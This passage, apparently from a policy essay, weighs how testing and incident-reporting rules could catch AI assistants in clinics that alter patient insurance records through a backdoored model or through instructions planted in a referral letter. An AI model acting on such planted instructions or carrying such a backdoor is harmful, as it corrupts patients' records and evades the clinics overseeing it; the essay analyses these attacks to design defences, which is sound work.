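On the other hand, nearly all the American duties described here either start when someone notices a problem or can be met without looking for this one. The repayment deadline starts when an overpayment is identified, the vendor reports incidents it is aware of, and the amendment process starts with a letter from the patient. A competent attacker would try to prevent all three. Practice Fusion is also a poor comparison, because its staff wrote down what they were doing, while a poisoned model leaves no such written record at the vendor.

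Testing would still help against some attacks. Prompt injection works without a secret trigger, so testers can plant instructions in a referral letter and see whether the agent changes the policyholder on the patient's record. It seems reasonable to require this test before a vendor sells an agent with write access, since the test is inexpensive and the failure is common. The EU already requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general models, but that testing is meant to find large-scale risks to society, which would not normally include errors in a clinic's insurance records.

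Incident reporting has more to offer against backdoors. Return to the example of 50 clinics that share an assistant, each with four altered records, and suppose that each altered record has a 25% chance of coming to light. The chance that a clinic finds at least two of its four is

1 − 0.75^4 − 4 × 0.25 × 0.75^3 ≈ 26%

About 37 of the 50 clinics would find one strange entry or none, and would have little reason to suspect the software. A central office that received every report would have about 50 entries, perhaps all with the same wrong address.

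Deciding what clinics must report is difficult. A rule limited to known tampering would produce almost no reports, because a clinic can't recognise tampering from one entry. A rule that covered every wrong entry by an assistant would overwhelm the office with reports of ordinary mistakes. The EU's future duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems mainly covers grave harm and breaches of fundamental rights, so a wrong policyholder would seldom qualify. A narrower rule might work better, such as requiring a report when an assistant has entered the same false value for two or more unrelated patients. Clinics would also report more readily if their reports couldn't be used to penalise them, which is how American law already treats much of the information that hospitals voluntarily share with patient-safety organisations.
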